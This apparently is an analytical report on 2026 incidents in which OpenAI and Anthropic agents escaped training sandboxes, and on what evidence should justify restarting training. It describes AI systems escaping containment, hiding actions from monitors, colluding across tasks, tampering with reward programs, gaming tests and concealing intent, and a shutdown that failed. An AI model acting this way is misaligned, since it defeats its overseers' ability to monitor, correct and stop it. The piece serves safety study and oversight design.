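The conditions also depended on the model. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and the strictest security for all work involving Astra or cybersecurity. For other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. A significant number of Astra workloads were still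 paused on 18 August.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, to see how models behaved in smaller runs and test its safeguards there first. A small run can't reproduce everything a model might learn in a larger one, but it can expose a broken task or an inadequate monitor at less risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity, similar to documents used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

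### The September escape and the second restart

OpenAI's new controls had already failed once by then. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in its training environment's network filtering and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

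Detection had worked well, but it didn't lead to a prompt stop. A team that checks only whether its monitor raises alerts would have passed this system. So the test before a restart should include an actual shutdown, triggered by the alert that would trigger it in an emergency.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It said work would resume after it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. These conditions did not apply to the model involved, which would not return to training. OpenAI planned a fresh run with further alignment improvements instead.

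In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline training environments and a large exercise in which its strongest models tried to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that in some experiments the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet or communicated with agents on separate tasks. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

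The company said it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a lower standard than finding no route at all, because it allows a restart even if a capable agent might still get out with effort, as long as someone would notice and stop it. Some standard of this kind is probably unavoidable, since no tester can prove that every flaw is gone, but it makes the restart depend heavily on the monitors and the shutdown system.

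On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

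Neither news report says whether the work that resumed on 1 October included the large run that OpenAI was holding back in August. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out different controls for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A model that meets the conditions for one stage must still meet those for the next.

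### Which limits become permanent

A limit should end when the reason for it no longer applies. This is easier to judge if responders write the reason down when they impose the limit. Without that record, staff may lift the limit to meet a deadline, or leave it in place because nobody remembers what it was for.

OpenAI lifted the general pause on reinforcement learning that it imposed in July, but it made the July restrictions on internet access part of the design of its research environment.

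| Limit | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Denial of all outbound access | OpenAI moved to a tightly controlled list of approved destinations |
| No internet access for high-risk work, directly or through another service | Became a standing rule, except for a service that supplies cached pages to specific workflows |
| Case-by-case approval for other research that needs the web | Became a standing rule |
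| Monitoring of models' tool use during training and evaluation | Became a standing requirement for the most capable models |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Ended in August, before the separate pause in September |

Limits on an agent use resources for as long as they stay in place. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. Its monitor for the long-running model also interrupted users too often at first, and OpenAI has kept adjusting it to reduce unnecessary pauses without weakening the protection. A lasting restriction needs this kind of maintenance because staff may look for ways around one that blocks ordinary work.

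### Fixing the permissions or fixing the model

After the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, people disagreed about what had to change before agents could safely be used again. Some security writers argued for tighter limits on what agents can access. Both companies tightened the limits and also changed how they trained their models. METR wanted independent researchers to establish the causes.

#### The case for tighter permissions

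Infosecurity Magazine argues that authority has replaced intelligence as the main security question. On this view, the models pursued the goals people had given them, and their environments failed to contain them. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* similarly treats the attack as a problem of internet infrastructure, and argues that no company can secure agents on its own.

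An enforced limit has a great advantage over training because it works even if no one understands why the model acted as it did. An agent with no route to a system can't harm it, whether through curiosity, confusion or a wish to cheat. The limit still applies when the operator switches models. Many organisations have no other choice, because they buy access to a model and can't retrain it.

Anthropic's incidents support this view. All three models used only basic techniques and got out through a connection that should have been closed. A properly sealed environment would have prevented every intrusion, whatever the models believed about their targets.

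Under this view, restarting the agent requires evidence about its environment. The operator would show which systems the agent can still reach, that leftover credentials no longer work, and that the model itself has tried hard to escape and failed. A live test would show that the monitor and the shutdown work together.

OpenAI's record is the main argument against stopping there. Its agents found new ways out in May, July and September, and more in the tests before the 1 October restart. Each repair fixed a real flaw, but the models kept looking for others. An operator that relies on permissions alone has to block every attempt, even as models get better at finding flaws.

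#### The case for changing training

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it still blamed its security but also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

The company ran an experiment that supported its concern about training. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company, and tampered with the program that calculated its rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

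This is good evidence that training can change what an agent does with the same opportunities. It doesn't show that cheating during training caused the July incidents. The researchers deliberately collected flawed environments, and another language model simulated the results of every tool call. Anthropic also says cheating is not the only cause of such behaviour.

Anthropic had already applied restart conditions to training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Training resumed from a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and let the flagged ones back only after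 they were repaired.

Narrowing an agent's permissions removes opportunities for a learned behaviour, but restoring an earlier copy of the agent also removes the behaviour. To do this, the operator has to notice the problem soon enough to know which copy doesn't have it.

To justify a restart on these grounds, the developer would have to show that the changed model behaves better both in the situations that led to the incident and in similar ones that were not in its training. The similar situations matter because a model can learn to pass the incident tests without behaving more carefully elsewhere. OpenAI found that better results on its incident tests carried over to real use of the long-running model, but it gives no figures.

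A model might also learn to hide the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI found that monitoring reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to conceal its intent. For the same reason, Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning, but it discovered that a fraction of its runs had done so accidentally. A fall in suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence for a restart unless suspicious actions also fall.

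#### The case for independent investigation

METR argues that neither repair can be trusted until someone knows what it has to fix. A repair based on OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, such as removing the answers from the internet, would not have changed the agents' tendency to try to fool the scorer.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a root-cause investigation should examine the safeguards in place, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause.

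To investigate, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also train models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR does not regard the July attack as an isolated case because its earlier Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

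The case for involving outsiders is strongest when a company is deciding whether to allow a restart, because the company judging the evidence is also paying for the delay. METR's proposal concerns investigations, not permission to resume work, but the questions METR wants answered suggest that it would accept a restart most readily if independent researchers had reproduced the behaviour and found that the proposed repair removed it.

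Neither company met that standard. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, and OpenAI had locked away the main model. Anthropic announced that its evaluations had resumed while it was still planning an independent review with METR.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Few businesses would leave an invoice agent idle that long over a wrong bank account number, and they wouldn't need to if the agent could no longer change account numbers. METR suggests starting with narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner, and reserving deeper ones for the most serious incidents.

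#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about whether to stop the models or only their riskiest uses in the meantime. Shortly before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic had cited its own 186-page risk report to argue that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. But Anthropic had by then paused evaluations and some training.

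Two experiments would help show whether the permissions or the model needed more repair. In the first, researchers would put the unchanged model into the repaired environment and count its escape attempts, including failed ones. If it kept trying, the new limits might be working, but the model would still be dangerous wherever limits were weaker. In the second, they would put the retrained model into a sealed copy of the old, flawed environment. Fewer attempts than the original model made there would show that training had made a difference.

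Operators who count only successful escapes can't distinguish an agent that has stopped trying to escape from one that tries 1,000 times and fails. Only the first is a good candidate for getting its permissions back.

For most workplace agents, tighter permissions are a more practical basis for a restart than changes to training, because operators can test permissions within days and rarely control the training. Models that can discover unknown software flaws need evidence about both their permissions and their intentions, because they may get past limits that would otherwise contain them whatever they intended. An independent investigation is also most valuable for these models. A developer that wants to resume before the investigation is complete could run the model offline and keep a copy of the original available to the investigators.
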